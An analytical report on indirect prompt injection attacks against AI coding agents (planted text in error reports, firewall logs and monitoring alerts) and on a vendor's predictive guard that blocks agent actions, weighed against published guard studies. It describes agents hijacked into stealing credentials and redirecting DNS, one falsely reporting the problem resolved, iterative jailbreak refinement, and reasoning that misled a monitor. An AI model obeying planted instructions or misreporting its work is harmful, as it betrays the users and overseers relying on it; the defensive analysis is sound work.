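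The idea was more than three years old by then. In February 2023, Kai Greshake and colleagues described indirect prompt injection under that name in *Not what you've signed up for*. They showed that an attacker could take over applications built on a language model, including Microsoft's Bing chatbot, by planting text where the model would later retrieve it. They also warned that planted text could control which outside services an application called. Few models could do much besides produce text at that time, so the worst outcomes mostly involved what a chatbot might tell its user.

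Later cases were increasingly similar to Tenet's. In May 2025 the security company Invariant Labs showed that text in a public bug report on the code-hosting site GitHub could make an agent leak material from private projects. The agent read the report through GitHub's MCP server, much as the agents Tenet targeted read reports through Sentry's.

LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) relays an account of a real attack of this kind on Cline, a coding agent, in February 2026. The attacker put an instruction in the title of a bug report. An AI bot that sorted Cline's bug reports read the title and carried out the instruction, which led to the attacker obtaining the key for publishing new versions of Cline. For eight hours, everyone who installed or updated Cline also got a second AI agent they had not asked for. There were about 4,000 downloads, which is not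 necessarily the same as the 4,000 machines in the headline.

Before June 2026, some attacks had hidden instructions in bug reports, some had travelled through MCP servers, and some had put unwanted software on developers' computers. Tenet added a channel that needs no account or login, because the key is public by design, and showed how many organisations have that channel open. Both findings are useful. The new name, "Agentjacking", mostly helps Tenet, although it may also help a head of security explain the danger to a board that has never heard of indirect prompt injection.

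TechSpective sees a more substantial difference. Many security teams have prepared for text that orders a model to forget its instructions, whereas Tenet's fake report looks like the next step in a diagnosis. Teams that screen only for suspicious phrases will miss it, but indirect prompt injection was already hard to stop because it disguises instructions as ordinary content.

### Ghostjacking

Sternberg, Poran and their colleague Ron Bobrov presented Ghostjacking on 9 August 2026 at DEF CON in Las Vegas. Callahan's *Agentjacking at DEF CON 34* gives the talk's title as "Your WAF Blocked Us, That Was The Exploit". A WAF, or web application firewall, checks requests to a website. The researchers attacked agents connected to three services: Cloudflare, which protects and delivers websites; Datadog, which monitors software; and Sentry again.

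The Cloudflare attack is the most surprising because it depends on the firewall working. An attacker hides instructions for an agent in a web request that the firewall will block. The firewall blocks the request and logs its text. When an analyst later asks an agent to review the blocked requests, the agent mistakes the instructions for a finding from a security scan. SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections* describes a demonstration in which the agent then changed the company's entries in the domain name system, the directory that browsers and mail servers use to find the company's servers. The change would have sent visitors and email to the attacker. The agent also reported the problem as resolved, according to SecurityWeek.

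The attack also depends on the agent's permissions. Cursor, the agent in the demonstration, could both read Cloudflare's records and change Cloudflare's settings. With permission only to read, it could have given the analyst bad advice but could not have redirected anything. Tenet stresses that Cloudflare manages and recommends the firewall rule in question, which explains how the text gets into the log. But a company still has to decide to let an agent change its domain.

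The Datadog attack closely resembles the original Agentjacking. Tenet found more than 2,700 Datadog keys in the public code of websites, and anyone holding such a key can plant a fake urgent alert. In Tenet's demonstration, an engineer asked Claude Code, running Anthropic's model Sonnet 4.6, to check for errors, and the agent ran the researchers' program, which took cloud credentials. The 2,700 figure has the same limits as the figure of 2,388 exposed Sentry keys. It is also harder to interpret because it counts keys, and one company may have several.

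The new Sentry attack adds a second AI agent, Seer, which Sentry uses to analyse errors for customers. Seer read the fake report and included the planted fix in its analysis. A coding agent that asked Sentry for help then received the fix as Seer's conclusion. This is probably the most important technical result in the talk. Even a system that labelled every error report as written by a stranger could lose the label, because the text now comes from Sentry's own agent. This will happen more often as companies let agents pass more work to one another.

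The researchers also used one AI agent to work out how to attack another. Each time the target refused, the attacking agent learned something about the wording it would accept and tried again, until the target complied. Tenet described this as a laboratory test with two separate sessions that had no memory of each other. A single refusal, like the one at Nutrient, is therefore weaker reassurance than it seems, because a determined attacker can test attacks in private on the same commercial model and send only the version that works.

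Jeff Brown, an adviser to IANS, noted a problem that the demonstrations don't cover. If an agent uses an employee's credentials to redirect a company's email, the records show that the employee did it. Brown expects that regulated firms will struggle to establish who was responsible and will lack the evidence that regulators want.

#### "Nine times out of ten"

Tenet reported that the Cloudflare attack worked nine times out of ten against Claude Code. SC Media gives the rate as 90% and links it to Sonnet 4.6. Neither SC Media nor SecurityWeek reports how many times the researchers ran the attack. If it succeeded in nine of ten runs, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is about 55% to nearly 100%. The method used to calculate this interval captures the true rate in at least 95% of repeated experiments. An attack with a true success rate of 55% would still succeed at least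 nine times in about one of every forty ten-run experiments. With 90 successes in 100 runs, the interval would narrow to about 82% to 95%.

Even with more runs, the rate would describe only one model in one set-up, tested with wording that the researchers had presumably refined until it worked. It can't be assumed to hold for other agents, or for the Datadog and Sentry attacks.

The difference between a 55% and a 95% success rate hardly matters to a company deciding whether to worry. An attacker can send as many blocked requests as she likes, and an agent that changes the company's domain settings half the time is unacceptable. The exact rate matters when someone claims to have reduced it. If a defence cut the attack's successes from nine in ten to six in ten, the change could easily be luck.

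#### "Half of Fortune 500 companies"

Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* (2026) opens with the claim that half of Fortune 500 companies are vulnerable, which it credits to Tenet's research. The claim is probably based on two figures given later in the article: 42% of the Fortune 500 are Cloudflare customers, and 48% are Datadog customers.

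Those figures are market shares, so they measure how many large companies have bought the services, not how many have connected an agent to them, given it permission to make changes and asked it to read text that strangers can write. A company that uses Cloudflare but has no agents counts towards the 42%, even though this attack cannot affect it.

Tenet has a much better number of its own. SC Media reports that the researchers found at least 48 organisations with a potentially susceptible Cloudflare set-up, including six confirmed members of the Fortune 500. Six is 1.2% of the 500, and about 3% of the 210 or so that use Cloudflare. The true number may be several times higher, because outsiders can't easily see which agents a company runs internally, but some of the set-ups counted may not be susceptible. Still, six confirmed companies and an unknown number of others is very different from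 half of the Fortune 500. Even the small number deserves attention, because Infosecurity Magazine reports that the organisations with this set-up include a global payments provider and a leading AI research lab.

#### What the vendors did

Tenet reported its findings to Cloudflare, Datadog and Sentry in June, about two months before the talk. The researchers told SC Media that they had reported everything and that the problems had been fixed "where fixable". They also called the underlying pattern "a design reality the platforms acknowledge cannot be closed at their end".

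That is Tenet's summary of the companies' views. SC Media, SecurityWeek and Infosecurity Magazine quote no one from Cloudflare, Datadog or Anthropic in their reports on the talk. The summary is believable for Sentry, given its earlier reply. Cloudflare might disagree, since it could reasonably answer that its firewall blocked the request as intended and that the customer chose what the agent could change.

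Before the talk, Anthropic did fix a separate flaw that Tenet had found in Claude Desktop, Anthropic's application for personal computers. The application is supposed to limit where data can go while Claude works, but a poisoned document could get data past that limit and out to an attacker. Anthropic did not issue a CVE, the public reference number that security teams use to track known flaws. Unlike an ordinary software fault such as this one, the three attacks through logs and alerts have no definite owner or repair.

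## How does Tenet's software try to stop a harmful action before it happens?

Tenet has revealed much about what its software watches but very little about how it predicts what an action will lead to. The fullest public account is the product's entry in CyberSecTools, a directory of security software, and that entry probably repeats Tenet's own wording. The other public sources are a press release, a short sales brochure from March 2026 or earlier, and a few news reports.

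Tenet calls its central method patent-pending, which means only that it has applied for a patent. Patent offices usually publish applications about 18 months after filing. An application has to explain the invention well enough for a specialist to reproduce it, so Tenet's would be a much better source than its marketing.

### Finding agents and recording what they do

According to CyberSecTools, the software first maps a company's agents, MCP connections and tools from traffic metadata (records of which program contacted which address and when, without the contents). This takes about three hours and ends with a risk assessment.

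Tenet's software should work well for coding agents, because a program on a laptop that keeps contacting a model provider is easy to notice. Agents that run on another company's servers, such as an assistant that comes with rented sales software, are harder to handle. Errico (2026), in *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)*, proposed an open specification for products that check agents' actions as they run, and CyberSecTools lists Tenet's product as aligned with it. Errico points out that the customer of a hosted agent doesn't control the network, the code or the machine. Outside software can then check the agent's actions only if the vendor lets it intervene before each one. Tenet may therefore find some agents that it can't stop.

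The software reconstructs whole sessions for the agents it can watch. It records who was using the agent, which tools the agent called, and what the agent seemed to be trying to do, so an investigator can later trace an incident to a particular user and agent.

CyberSecTools also lists two stages that don't block anything themselves. One continuously assesses the risk from each agent. The other automatically attacks the customer's agents before a new version goes into use, with methods from Tenet's laboratory and from honeypots, which are decoy systems that attract real attackers.

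### What the sensor can see

According to SecurityWeek, Tenet's sensor, the Guardian Agent, combines three views of an agent: the behaviour of the operating system, the network and tool calls, and the model's reasoning. Tenet says in its brochure that the sensor sits "inside the agent process", where it can compare what the model asked for with what the computer then did.

The comparison matters because a tool call and the action that follows can each look harmless on their own. A tool call might read "run the build script" while the script also sends a file to a stranger. Monitoring only the tool call would miss the upload, and monitoring only the upload couldn't show that nobody had asked for it.

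Tenet hasn't explained how it joins these views, but a published system shows that it can be done. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a sensor that reads an agent's exchanges with its model and records the programs the agent starts, the files it opens and the connections it makes. The sensor links a model's reply to a later event by checking whether the agent started the program responsible, whether the event came shortly after the reply, and whether the same file name or command appears in both. It slowed the agent by about 3% on average across three coding tasks that took between 23 and 128 seconds without it.

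Zheng and colleagues also tested it on a planted instruction that made an agent send out a system file as if this were part of building a program. The sensor reduced 521 events to 37, and a second language model correctly identified the attack. But the second model ran alongside the agent without delaying its actions, so it explained the theft only after it had happened. This is good evidence that Tenet can record sessions as it claims. Blocking is harder because the software has to judge an action before the agent carries it out.

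Where the sensor runs also involves a trade-off. According to Errico, software inside the agent's own program collects the most detail, including the user's original request, but a bug or malicious code can bypass it. A sensor in the core of the operating system is very hard to bypass, but it detects only that a program opened a connection, not that the agent was emailing a customer list. Tenet appears to use both, which is sensible.

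The model's reasoning is the least dependable of the three views. Some model providers return only a summary of it, and the reasoning itself can be misleading. For example, Mythos 5's talk of a simulation misled one of Anthropic's monitors.

### What does Agent-side Simulation predict?

Tenet gives two different descriptions of what Agent-side Simulation does. In its press release, Tenet says the method predicts an agent's likely next actions, and SiliconANGLE's *Ex-Cisco researchers launch Tenet Security to lock down rogue AI agents* (2026) describes it the same way. But in its brochure, Tenet says it simulates the outcome of an action the agent is about to take.

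Tenet may predict both an agent's next actions and what a known command will do to a real system. The effect of a command is usually easier to predict, because the command is already there to read, whereas predicting the next actions means guessing what a language model will write. The effect is also what most people would want to know before allowing the command.

Tenet's "simulation" is presumably a forecast by a model, since CyberSecTools says the product works without sandboxes, though the word suggests a trial run on a copy of the system. A trial run would often be more reliable. For instance, a database can usually report how many records a deletion would remove before making the deletion permanent. But trial runs take time, and many systems have no copy to run them on.

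According to CyberSecTools, Tenet's models run "on-device", which should mean on the same machine as the agent. This avoids network delays, and the customer's data doesn't have to leave the machine. But a model has to be small to run quickly on an ordinary laptop, and small models are generally worse at predicting what a complicated command will do.

SecurityWeek describes the method as "not a rule based activity", which can be true of the forecast but hardly of the whole product. The product still needs a way to turn a forecast into a decision, even if it is only a threshold for how much risk to allow. Errico's specification also requires fixed rules for actions that are never acceptable, such as deleting a production database.

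Accounts differ on how often the simulation runs. CyberSecTools says the product evaluates every action, while SecurityWeek reports that the simulation starts after the sensor has flagged something suspicious. Both could be right if a quick check covers every action and the simulation runs only on those it flags. The product would then miss any harmful action that the quick check didn't flag. For example, if the quick check flagged 90% of harmful actions and the simulation recognised 95% of those, the product would stop about 86% of all harmful actions.

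Errico writes in the specification that "Security cannot rely on predicting agent behavior," meaning that nobody can test an agent beforehand and then trust it. Errico recommends judging each action as it comes, in light of everything the agent has done so far. Forecasting the outcome of a proposed action fits that advice well, but blocking an agent because of what it might do several steps later does not.

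### A worked example: clearing the wrong database

The following case is a reconstruction from Tenet's descriptions, not a record of the product in use. The mistake in it is realistic. PocketOS lost its live database to a coding agent, and Anthropic has recorded an agent used by its own staff trying to alter a production database without being asked.

A developer asks her coding agent to clear the test database before a demonstration. Tenet's software has already found the agent and its database connection, and it records the session, starting with her request. The agent looks for the database's address in a settings file, which contains two addresses with similar names. It picks the one for the live database, then writes a command that deletes every customer record.

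The sensor holds the command before it reaches the database. The command clears a database, as the developer requested, and the model's reasoning mentions the test database throughout. Only the address is wrong. The simulation forecasts that the command will delete real customers' records and stop the company's website from working. Tenet's software blocks the command and shows the developer that she asked for the test database but the connection leads to the live one.

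This is a hard case for a tool that compares actions with requests. Errico uses almost the same request, "clean up my test data", as an example of when a tool should be more willing to allow a deletion. Errico also suggests measuring how far an agent has drifted from its task by turning the request and the action into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and then calculating:

distance = 1 − cosine similarity of the two lists

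The cosine similarity is close to 1 when two texts mean nearly the same thing, so a small distance suggests the agent is still on task. Here the distance would probably be small whichever database the agent chose.

The block therefore depends on knowing which database is live. If somebody has labelled it, a simple rule against deleting records there would work as well as a simulation. Otherwise, the software would have to infer which database is live, perhaps from how much customer traffic each one handles. Tenet hasn't said whether its software can do this.

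Simulation would be more useful if the agent had run an old script with a name like "reset" instead of writing the deletion command itself. The command to run the script wouldn't show that anything would be deleted. To detect the danger, the software would have to read the script and work out which database it would connect to.

### Choices that Tenet has to make

The database example requires predicting only one step. Longer forecasts quickly become unreliable. If a model predicted an agent's next action correctly a hypothetical 90% of the time, and each prediction were independent, it would get five actions in a row right about 59% of the time and ten in a row about 35%. The model doesn't always need to predict the exact sequence, because different sequences can lead to the same harm, but a ten-step forecast is still a weak reason to interrupt someone's work.

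Predicting many steps ahead may also be unnecessary. If an agent reads a confidential file and later tries to email it to a stranger, a tool that checks every action can allow the first step and block the email based on what the agent has already read. Longer forecasts help mainly when an early step prevents the tool from checking later ones, such as when the agent hands the job to a machine that has no sensor.

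Tenet also has to define harm. Sternberg told TechSpective that no single set of rules would suit every business, because even telling a legitimate software package from a malicious one requires knowing the business. Tenet faces this difficulty as much as the AI laboratories do. A small model on a laptop can't identify a company's deletion of old invoices every January as routine unless somebody has supplied that information or the model has processed an earlier deletion. Tenet says its sensor flags deviations from an agent's usual behaviour, which might help, but a legitimate new task is also a deviation.

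When the forecast is uncertain, the software could do more than allow or block. Errico's specification has five possible decisions:

- allow the action
- deny it
- change it, for example by pointing the deletion at the test database
- ask a person
- defer it until more information arrives

A deferred action that gets no answer in time is denied by default. Later actions that depend on a deferred action must also wait, and the number of waiting actions is limited. Asking a person is the obvious choice in the database example, but it works badly in general because agents can take hundreds of actions a minute and people who see too many requests start approving them without reading them.

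Tenet's brochure describes a more drastic measure, a "kill switch" that cuts off the agent's access. This is safer than blocking one command if an attacker controls the agent, since the agent may try another way to do harm. If the agent has only made a mistake, cutting off its access is excessive and could leave a job half finished. Tenet presumably wants both options, but its brochure doesn't explain when the software would use each.

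### Can it decide in 30 milliseconds?

Tenet says in its brochure that 95% of its checks add less than 30 milliseconds of delay. Developers would not notice this, because an agent often waits a second or more for its own model before each step. CyberSecTools says the checks add no delay at all, which can't be literally true.

It is less clear that a model can forecast an action's outcome so quickly. *Parallax* (2026) describes a system that checks agents' actions with rules, a small classifier and a full language model, and gives timings for each. *RealGuard* (2026), *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (2025) and *LiteLMGuard* (2025) give timings for models that screen text for attacks or harmful content. The model in *LiteLMGuard* ran on phones. Screening text is probably easier than predicting what a command will do to a company's systems. In the table, parameters are the numbers a model learns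 in training, and a larger model has more of them.

| Type of check | Time per check | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Under 1 ms | *Parallax* |
| Small classifier on a graphics processor | 12 ms | *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* |
| The same classifier on an ordinary processor | 110 ms | *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* |
| Model with 1 billion parameters, verdict only | 29 ms | *RealGuard* |
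| Model with 8 billion parameters, verdict only | 68 ms | *RealGuard* |
| Small model on a phone | About 135 ms | *LiteLMGuard* |
| Call to a commercial language model | 2,089 ms (median) | *Parallax* |

At the 95th percentile, the commercial model took about 3.4 seconds, more than 100 times Tenet's figure. So Tenet can't be sending most actions to a model like that and waiting for an answer. A very small model could meet the limit on fast hardware, but many company laptops have no powerful graphics processor, and the brochure doesn't specify which machines Tenet used.

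The claim is easier to believe if SecurityWeek is right that only suspicious actions go to the simulation. If fewer than one action in twenty went there, the 95th percentile would reflect only the quick check, and the simulation could take three seconds without changing the published figure. Even a single filter can take far longer on some requests than is typical. One version of the filter in *Reflex-Guard* (2026) had a median time of 41 milliseconds, but the slowest 1% of requests took 326 milliseconds or more.

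A slower check might be acceptable anyway, and Tenet's speed is an advantage only if its quick answers are also good. Over a task of 200 actions, checks of 30 milliseconds each add six seconds, while checks of 2.1 seconds each add seven minutes. The longer delay would annoy a developer who is waiting but hardly matters for a job that runs overnight. A company could also use the slow check only for actions that are difficult to undo.

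#### Explaining the block

Tenet promises a trace that explains each block. Writing an explanation takes a model longer than giving a verdict, and in *RealGuard* it added between 218 and 245 milliseconds. But *Protect* (2025) describes a system that releases its verdict as soon as it is ready and writes the reasons afterwards. Tenet could do the same and still block within 30 milliseconds.

A model may give convincing reasons that didn't lead to its verdict, particularly if it writes them afterwards. For the developer in the example, the most useful explanation would be the evidence: her request, the command and the address it was going to. Errico requires a signed record of every decision, including the policy that matched. If Tenet's forecasts don't rely on rules, it is unclear what would go in that part of the record. Errico allows the label "AARM-compliant" only for products that meet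 this and five other core requirements, so "aligned" is a weaker claim.

### How many false alarms would there be?

Harmful actions are rare, so even an accurate tool can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a company's agents take 1,000,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful. A tool catches 99% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. Those rates would be good for a real product, but the tool would still raise about 1,000 false alarms and only about 10 correct ones.

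True alarms: 10 × 0.99 = 9.9

False alarms: 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

The tool raises about 1,010 alarms, and only about 1% of them are real. Catching every harmful action instead of 99% would add a tenth of a true alarm. Reducing the false-alarm rate makes much more difference:

| Harmless actions wrongly flagged | False alarms per million actions | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | About 4,000 | About 1 in 400 |
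| 0.1% | About 1,000 | About 1 in 100 |
| 0.01% | About 100 | About 1 in 11 |
| 0.001% | About 10 | About 1 in 2 |

Whether 1,000 false alarms is too many depends on who has to deal with them. If 500 developers each have an agent that takes 200 actions a day, the agents take a million actions in ten working days, and each developer gets about one false alarm a week. That sounds tolerable, but a security team that reviewed all 1,000 at five minutes each would need about 83 hours. If the developers dismissed their own alarms, the team would save that time, but the developers would learn that an alarm is nearly always wrong, and one of them might dismiss the real one.

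False alarms also do more harm in a tool that blocks actions than in one that only sends alerts, because each one stops somebody's work. Tenet therefore has a strong reason to block an action only when it is fairly sure the action is harmful, but that would let more harmful actions through.

Anthropic's figures for Claude Code's auto mode, which also checks actions before they run, show the same trade-off. According to the blog gu-log (2026), auto mode's first stage wrongly flagged 8.5% of 10,000 real actions, while the full system wrongly flagged 0.4%. But the full system missed 17% of harmful actions, compared with 6.6% for the first stage alone, in 52 real cases where a model had overstepped its instructions. Anthropic evidently thinks this is good enough for everyday use. In August 2026, it announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that most of its subscription plans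 would use auto mode by default.

The rates also depend heavily on the test. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a stress test of auto mode on 128 variations of four routine jobs, such as restarting a service or deleting old files. Auto mode missed 81% of the harmful actions and wrongly flagged 19.8% of the harmless ones.

Tenet gives no comparable figures in its press release or brochure. Both also leave out:

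- what the 30-millisecond figure timed, and on what hardware
- how large the models are and how many steps ahead they predict
- what happens to an action when the forecast is uncertain
- whether agents stop or carry on unchecked if the sensor fails

A customer could measure the false-alarm rate by having the software spend two weeks recording the actions it would have blocked, without blocking any. The detection rate is harder to measure because, at ten harmful actions in a million, too few real ones would occur. The customer would have to stage some, for example by asking agents to clear a test database and giving them the address of a dummy database that looks live.

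## What evidence is there that predicting an agent's actions prevents harm?

Researchers have fairly good evidence, at least from simulated tasks, that a forecast can help software decide whether to block an agent's action. Tenet has published nothing comparable about its own product. It offers two short customer stories and a few usage figures, none of which shows how often the software prevented harm.

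### Tenet's customer reports

In its launch press release, Tenet Security describes a customer as a "legal-sector enterprise" with $1 billion in annual recurring revenue. This customer went from two agent deployments to more than twenty in six months while using Tenet's software, which detected and blocked more than ten attempted attacks in that time. TechSpective calls the customer a law firm, but annual recurring revenue is a subscription-business measure, so the customer more likely sells legal software or information.

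The growth in agents is weak evidence of safety, because the company might have added them anyway. The blocked attacks are more relevant, but Tenet doesn't explain what it counted as an attempt. Some could have been automated probes like those every public website receives, or tests by the customer's own staff. The only attack Tenet identifies is a "critical XSS attack". XSS, or cross-site scripting, makes a website run an attacker's code in another visitor's browser. Web firewalls already try to block this old type of attack, so stopping it may not have required predicting an agent's actions.

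The number of missed attacks matters just as much as the number blocked. Ten blocked attacks could be ten out of ten or ten out of fifty, and Tenet's software can't count the ones it failed to notice, so somebody else would have to look for them. There is also no comparison group, such as similar agents at the same company running without Tenet's software, so nobody can tell how many of the ten would have done any damage.

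In Tenet's other story, an agent at a Fortune 1000 company ran up tens of thousands of dollars in unnecessary token costs over a weekend. Tenet identified the agent before the company could deploy it more widely. This may have saved the company a lot of money later, but it didn't prevent the weekend's losses. Either Tenet's software wasn't set to block the agent or it didn't detect the waste in time. A spending limit would probably have stopped the agent sooner.

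TechSpective points out that these numbers come from Tenet and treats them as "useful anecdotes", which seems right. They suggest that real companies use the product and that it detects some activity worth knowing about.

### The usage figures and the "five times" claim

Tenet Security also claims in its brochure to have analysed one million agent sessions and to protect 24 million users "in production". That is 24 users for every session, so most of these users can't have run an agent that Tenet watched. They may be the customers of Tenet's customers, in which case one popular consumer service could account for nearly all of them. Analysing a session also doesn't necessarily mean protecting anyone, since Tenet could have analysed recordings of sessions that had already finished.

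A million sessions could still be very informative, although the total alone only measures how much data the company has processed. If each session had 20 actions, and ten in every million actions were harmful, the sessions would contain about 200 harmful actions. Tenet could report how many of those it blocked, how many it found only afterwards and how many harmless actions it stopped.

The claim that companies run up to five times more agents than their security teams realise has become stronger as others have repeated it. Tenet's press release said "as many as 5x", and SecurityWeek reported that Tenet "believes" organisations "may have" that many. SiliconANGLE wrote that organisations "often" have as many as five times more, and TechSpective dropped "as many as" and wrote that "many companies" have five times more.

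These versions mean different things. Suppose Tenet scanned ten companies, and nine knew about all their agents while the tenth knew about one in five. "As many as five times" would then be true, although the typical company had no unknown agents. Companies that invite a security startup to look for hidden agents are also more likely than others to have them. The count also depends on how an agent is defined, because fifty installations of the same coding assistant could count as fifty agents or one. An outside check would need a definition of an agent, a random sample of companies, and each security team's estimate, recorded before the scan.

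Even a correct figure would only support the need for a product that finds agents. It wouldn't show that the product can predict what they do.

### Has anyone else tested Tenet's product?

Searches up to early December 2026 found no independent evaluation of Tenet's product. OECD's *Tenet Security Launches to Prevent Malicious AI Agent Actions in Enterprises* is an AI-generated entry in a news monitor, based on coverage of the launch. CyberSecTools compares the product with a rival from Evoke Security by features, price and the size of company each suits, but doesn't test whether either stops an attack.

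The most surprising gap in the evidence is that Tenet hasn't published a test of its software against its own attack, Agentjacking. Its researchers reported that the attack succeeded 85% of the time against three popular coding agents, and they could easily have repeated it on the same agents with Tenet's software switched on. SecurityWeek's launch article says the platform will stop these attacks, but it doesn't cite a test. A test by Tenet would not be independent, and Tenet knows the attack unusually well, but the result would be better evidence than either customer story.

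### How researchers have tested the idea

Researchers have used language models to simulate what an agent's actions might cause since at least 2023. That year Yangjun Ruan and colleagues published ToolEmu, which had a language model imitate an agent's tools. This exposed risky behaviour without connecting the agent to a real server or bank account. ToolEmu was meant for testing agents before use, whereas the systems below monitor an agent at work and evaluate each action before it runs.

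*SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) uses a large language model to forecast each action's effects, both on the next screen and on the rest of the task. The model compares the forecast with written safety rules. If the action would break a rule, the agent gets an explanation and must propose a different action. The team tested this on ordinary desktop software and on websites with planted instructions.

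*JANUS* (Xiong, Hao and colleagues, 2026) trained a model called Vanguard to write a short summary of where a session is heading and then use the summary to judge whether the session is safe. Vanguard's 75,180 training examples came from sessions in which language models played both the agent and its tools, much as in ToolEmu.

*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) takes a different approach because large language models are slow. It keeps a running summary of the session as a fixed-length list of numbers. For each proposed action, it predicts how the list would change and calculates two scores, one for immediate danger and one for danger building up over several steps. If either score is too high, it holds or blocks the action.

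These three teams tested their own inventions, while Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested the general idea in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*. They ran four recent models as agents under three conditions: without forecasts, with forecasts that the agent could request and ignore, and with a guard that had to approve each action based on a forecast. The agents did simulated household chores and digital tasks with rules about which data and tools they could use.

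| Study | What it measured | Without the guard | With the guard | Useful work | Time or computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Tasks in which the agent kept to the rules | 87% (desktop), 54.8% (web) | 99% (desktop), 97.6% (web) | Task success rose from 22% to 35% (desktop) and from 63.1% to 97.6% (web) | Delay about tripled |
| Xiong and colleagues | Attacks or unsafe runs that succeeded, average of four tests | 39.7% | 7.1% | Unchanged at 68% on the one test that measured it | Not in the main results |
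| Lin and colleagues | Unsafe recorded runs that the guard flagged, four tests | Not applicable | 74.2% to 96.3% | Guard flagged 3.7% to 29.4% of safe runs | 25 ms per check |
| Zhao and colleagues | Safety score out of 100 on digital tasks, average of four agents | 70.8 | 77.5 | Completion score fell from 86.8 to 83.2 | 6.3 times as many tokens |

The rows measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the systems, but all of them support using a guard of this kind for digital tasks. For household chores, however, the share finished safely rose for only one of the four agents, from about 20% to 33%, and fell for the other three.

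Lin and colleagues also ran a live test with GPT-5.1 as the agent. Their guard had the best balance of safety and utility among those they compared, with a safety rate of 72.9% and a utility rate of 90.4%, but it still left a good deal of unsafe behaviour.

### Does the forecast itself help?

Any careful check before each action might reduce harm, even without a forecast. To find out what the forecast adds, researchers have to remove it and leave everything else in place.

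On three of their four tests, Xiong and colleagues compared their full system with a version trained without forecasting. Attacks succeeded or runs were unsafe 7.2% of the time with the full system and 14.9% of the time without forecasting. The agent also finished fewer ordinary tasks without forecasting, 52.6% instead of 68%. When the team gave the model a correct summary of what happened next, the rate of successful attacks or unsafe runs fell to 5.2%, so imperfect forecasts provided most of the available benefit.

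This is the most direct support for Tenet's idea, but the full system writes more text before it gives a verdict, and language models often judge better when they write out their reasoning first. A fairer comparison would have had the other version write an equally long analysis of what the agent had already done.

DreamGuard doesn't have this problem because it writes nothing. On a test of data leaks and similar security problems, Lin and colleagues removed the step that predicts the session's next state. Without that step, the guard caught almost the same share of unsafe runs (76.1% instead of 77.2%), but it flagged 25.4% of safe runs instead of 9.8%. The main benefit of predicting on this test was fewer false alarms, which would be valuable for a product that blocks actions.

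Zhao and colleagues are more sceptical, and report that safety gains can persist when the forecasts are corrupted. However, four of their five corrupted versions kept the guard's original verdict on whether the action was risky, and damaged or removed only the accompanying information. When they replaced the explanation with irrelevant text, for example, one agent's safety score rose by 3.5 points and its completion score fell by 10.5. So the verdict was probably enough to keep the agent safe, while the explanation helped it find another way to do the job.

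The fifth version reversed the verdicts, so the guard allowed actions it had classified as risky and blocked those it had classified as safe. The agent scored 90.1 for safety, higher than with the correct forecasts, but only 13.7 for completion. It was safe mainly because it got almost nothing done. A company selling a blocking product could achieve an excellent safety score in the same way, so the score means little unless the company also reports how much work the agents finished.

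They also replaced the forecasts with real trial runs, carrying out each proposed action in a separate copy of the system. The trial runs did no better, with a safety score of 84.7 compared with 85.1 for the forecasts. The remaining violations came later in the tasks, after actions that had looked fine in the trial runs. The comparison covers only one agent, but it slightly favours Tenet's decision to work without sandboxes.

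### How far ahead can a guard see?

The main reason to prefer a forecast to a check of the current action is to predict delayed harm, but the evidence that this works is thinner. Chen and colleagues list 44 desktop tasks in which harm might appear only later, such as storing a password in plain text. The agent kept to the rules in all 44 with their guard and in 41 (93.2%) without it, so the guard's advantage on delayed harm comes from three tasks.

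Xiong and colleagues tested early warning by varying how much of each run Vanguard could see. With no guard, about 43% of runs across three tests were unsafe or ended in a successful attack. The rate fell to 28% when Vanguard saw the first quarter of a run, 17.5% when it saw the first half, and 7.2% when it saw the whole run. Early forecasts therefore have some value, but most of the reduction came from evidence that appeared after the first quarter.

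Zhao and colleagues asked seven models to predict which of an agent's upcoming actions would be risky, up to six actions ahead in the digital tasks. Several models missed many more risky actions when predicting beyond the current one, though their overall accuracy barely changed. Accuracy is misleading here because most actions are safe. If 5 actions in 100 were risky, a model that called every action safe would be 95% accurate but miss all 5 risky ones.

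That is a further reason for Tenet to concentrate on what a proposed command will do and not on the agent's next several moves.

### What does the protection cost?

Studies have found different effects of predictive guards on how much useful work agents complete. Chen and colleagues found that a guard helped their agent finish more tasks, while Zhao and colleagues found that three of their four agents completed less of the digital work. The difference may come from the agents. Chen and colleagues used GPT-4o, an older model that finished only 22% of the desktop tasks alone, and a newer and probably stronger model gave it advice. Zhao and colleagues' agents already had completion scores above 83, and each normally received forecasts from a copy of the same model, so advice could help them less and interruptions could set them back more.

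Strong recent agents are a better guide to what Tenet's customers will use. A reasonable guess is that these agents would complete slightly less work on average, with larger drops for some. GLM-5.3-Flash's completion score fell by 8.4 points, while Gemini-3.7-Flash's didn't fall.

The size of the predicting model also matters, particularly if Tenet's runs on the customer's own machine. Chen and colleagues trained a small model with 8 billion parameters to imitate larger ones. With its help, the agent followed the rules in 94% of desktop tasks. With a general safety reminder in its instructions instead, the agent followed the rules in 95% of tasks but finished fewer tasks (16% compared with 23%). The small model had learned from examples from the same set of tasks, which should have helped it.

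DreamGuard is more promising for Tenet because it shows that a guard can make some kind of forecast in less than 30 milliseconds. Lin and colleagues trained it on an H100, a graphics chip made for data centres, and an ordinary laptop would probably be slower. DreamGuard averaged 25 milliseconds, whereas Tenet claims that 95% of its checks take less than 30. DreamGuard's forecast is a list of numbers that nobody can read, so it couldn't by itself supply the explanation that Tenet promises with each block. SafePred forecasts in words, which could supply an explanation, but it took between 7 and 19 seconds per check in Lin and colleagues' tests.

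### Why a fixed test can flatter a defence

In a fixed test, the attacks and tasks stay the same whatever the defence does. This makes results easy to compare, but developers can adjust a defence until it handles those cases, sometimes without meaning to. The defence may then rely on patterns specific to the test, such as the phrases its creators use in planted instructions.

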